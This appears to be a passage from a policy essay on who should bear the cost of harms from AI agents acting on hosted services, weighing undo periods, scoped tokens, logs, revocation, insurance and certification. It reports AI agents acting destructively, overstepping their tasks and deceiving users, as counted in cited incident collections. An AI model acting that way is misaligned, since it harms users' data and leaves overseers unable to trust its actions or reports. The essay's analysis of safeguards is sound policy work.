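Once all 50 hosts have undo periods, only $5 million of losses remain. The developer's measure then saves 40% of that, or $2 million, and just breaks even. So the value of a duty on either developers or services depends on what the other already does. In this example, though, the undo periods would still save $27 million and cost $10 million if the developer had acted first.

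The result also depends on both measures working against the same kind of harm. Suppose agents at these hosts also leak data, at a yearly cost of $10 million. An undo period can't retrieve leaked data. If the developer's measure also prevents 40% of the leaks, it saves another $4 million a year and is again well worth its cost.

### The service doesn't know what the user wanted

Critics of a duty on services argue that a service can't enforce instructions it never sees. Otsuka and colleagues list checking an agent's actions against its user's intent among the problems that no current technology or regulation solves. Abdelwahab, of the hosting company Railway, likewise says that a person running a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

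This is a good argument against making services responsible for every bad outcome. It is a much weaker argument against requiring undo periods, logs and revocation, which work the same way whether or not the user wanted the agent's action. Narrow tokens require somebody to judge what the task needs, but the customer can do that if the service offers sensible choices.

### Small services and the cost of the duty

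In the invented example, an undo period saves $90 per customer and costs $200,000, so a host needs about 2,200 customers to break even. A host with 500 customers would spend $200,000 to prevent $45,000 of losses, and might reasonably close instead.

The cost could fall, since small services often run on larger ones. A shop that rents its database from a large host could offer the host's undo period to its own customers for far less than it would cost to build one. If the law put the duty on large hosts first, many small services would get most of the protection as part of the hosting they already pay for.

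An exemption for small services leaves their customers exposed. A young company may hold valuable records for a few hundred clients, as PocketOS did for car rental firms. A threshold based on the value of the data would fit the risk better than one based on headcount, but it would be much harder to check.

### Would developers take less care?

If hosts prevent most of the damage, agent developers may decide that careful testing is no longer worth the money. *Multiple Gatekeepers* examines a related problem in corporate deals, where companies typically use several gatekeepers for one transaction. How well one gatekeeper deters fraud can depend on what the others do. The article compares gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate.

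Some relaxation would be harmless. In the invented example, if a developer dropped its measure after every host had added an undo period, it would save $2 million and cause $2 million in extra losses. The danger is that it would also drop protection against leaks, or against deletions at a 51st host without an undo period.

One answer is to keep the developer liable for the losses that remain. The developer would then weigh the cost of each measure against the harm it still prevents, which is the same trade-off society faces. If services had to pay for everything, the developer would lack this incentive.

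### A reason to shut agents out

Making services liable might also lead them to block agents. Even with an undo period, the host in the example would face $100,000 of losses a year. If it had to pay for those losses and earned less than that from customers who use agents, blocking all agents would be its cheapest precaution. Liability would also give it a respectable excuse for keeping out a rival's product, which critics suspect is Amazon's motive in the dispute over Comet.

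Companies that police others on the state's behalf can help regulators with few resources. But Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, warns that a badly designed arrangement creates broad, unaccountable authority. This problem is older than AI agents. Lane recalls that in 2011 Amazon abruptly cut off Lendle, an ebook-lending service.

Zhang and Xu modelled how this power affects investment. If a platform can block any agent, developers and users have less reason to invest in making agents work well there, because the platform can refuse access or demand a share after they have invested. If users can bring any agent, investment recovers, but developers don't bear all the risks they create. Agent developers invested less under platform control in all 14 versions of the model. In 13 of them, the best certification scheme did better than either extreme. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for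 illustration, so the results test their reasoning but give little evidence of the size of the effect in any real market.

One proposal would let a service refuse a certified agent only on evidence. The service would have to log its technical reasons and allow an appeal, and emergency suspensions would have a time limit. These protections seem sensible, but a small service may find it burdensome to write up and defend each refusal.

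Hosts are less likely to exclude agents if they must provide particular safeguards than if they must pay for all losses. A host that must offer undo to everyone does not need to judge which agents are trustworthy, and turning agents away would not relieve it of the duty to offer undo.

### Users want agents that work

People connect agents to save effort, and each new check reduces that saving. Undo periods barely interrupt an agent, but requiring a person to confirm actions on their phone does. Zhang and Xu would therefore reserve extra confirmation for high-risk actions, such as making irreversible transfers, changing security settings and deleting important data, and require much less of an agent that only compares prices.

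Users also complain about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. Only 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm, while about 79% caused minor damage or none. Nobody has verified the reports, but if the pattern is roughly right, there is decent reason to add low-burden safeguards against rare disasters and little reason to interrupt users at every step.

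### What a minimum duty might include

Abdelwahab says that on Railway, destructive actions should be reversible, tokens should have scopes that match the task, and agents should use connections designed for them. That is a notable concession from a host, though Crane also wanted confirmation from a person.

Zhang and Xu say that a user should be able to withdraw an agent's authority without closing her account, and that doing so should cancel the agent's active credentials and stop any work in progress. She should also be able to see what the agent did, when, and under what authorisation. Zhang and Xu present these as requirements for a valid delegation, so the agent's developer would share the work of meeting them with the service.

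Logs are more useful if the service keeps its own. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and engaged in some form of deception. A log that the agent software controls is not much help after such a case. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, assumes a regulator, auditor or business partner who doesn't trust the operator at all. That is probably the right test for a log that may be needed to settle a lawsuit.

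A duty of this kind has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. The time limits in the table are only examples.

| Duty | What an inspector could test | Most promising way to require it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens by default | A new token has no permissions until the customer adds them, and one option is read-only | Procurement |
| Undo for destructive actions | The customer can reverse a test deletion for 48 hours, whether it came through the website or the API | Law, with help from insurers |
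| Logs | The customer can export a record that identifies the agent and user, and altering the record leaves traces | Certification |
| Quick revocation | A cancelled token fails within five minutes, and queued work stops | Procurement or certification |

### Law, procurement, insurance and certification

The duty to provide undo is the easiest of these to write into law, because the law can specify the required result in one sentence and leave the engineering to the service. It would need exceptions, such as for personal data that a customer has to erase promptly. For payments and emails, the law could require either a delay before they take effect or approval on a separate device.

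Legislators would find it harder to write rules for tokens. The right permissions for a payment service would be useless for a calendar, and a general demand for "appropriate" scopes would leave judges to work out the details. A large customer can set precise requirements. A hospital group buying a database, for instance, could require a token that can read appointments but not change them, and have its own staff test it before signing the contract. Small customers would benefit only if the service then offered the same type of token to everyone.

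Insurance could reward services for safeguards that the law doesn't require. In the invented example, an insurer covering data loss expects to pay out $100 a year for each customer of a host without an undo period and $10 for each customer of a host with one. It could offer the second group a much lower premium, and customers would start asking hosts whether they offer an undo period. Zhang and Xu also propose requiring developers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or post a bond before certification, so that there is money to pay victims.

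Insurers need reliable loss figures to set such prices, and published incident counts don't provide them. Until insurers have their own claims data, they will probably have to base premiums on a checklist of safeguards, which might still encourage services to adopt them.

Certification depends heavily on who does it. Zhang and Xu consider three possible certifiers for agents. Platforms know their own systems best but may use the standard against rivals. Governments are more neutral but slow to update technical rules. Independent auditors under public oversight would avoid some of both problems, but they would add expense, and platforms or established developers might still capture them. A service's own safeguards would also need an outside certifier, since the service has a strong incentive to pass itself.

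Lane scored 26,828 API providers on how ready they are for agents, demonstrating that outsiders can assess services in bulk. A score based on public information can show whether a provider documents a read-only token, but to find out whether an undo period works, someone has to open an account, delete something through the API and try to get it back.
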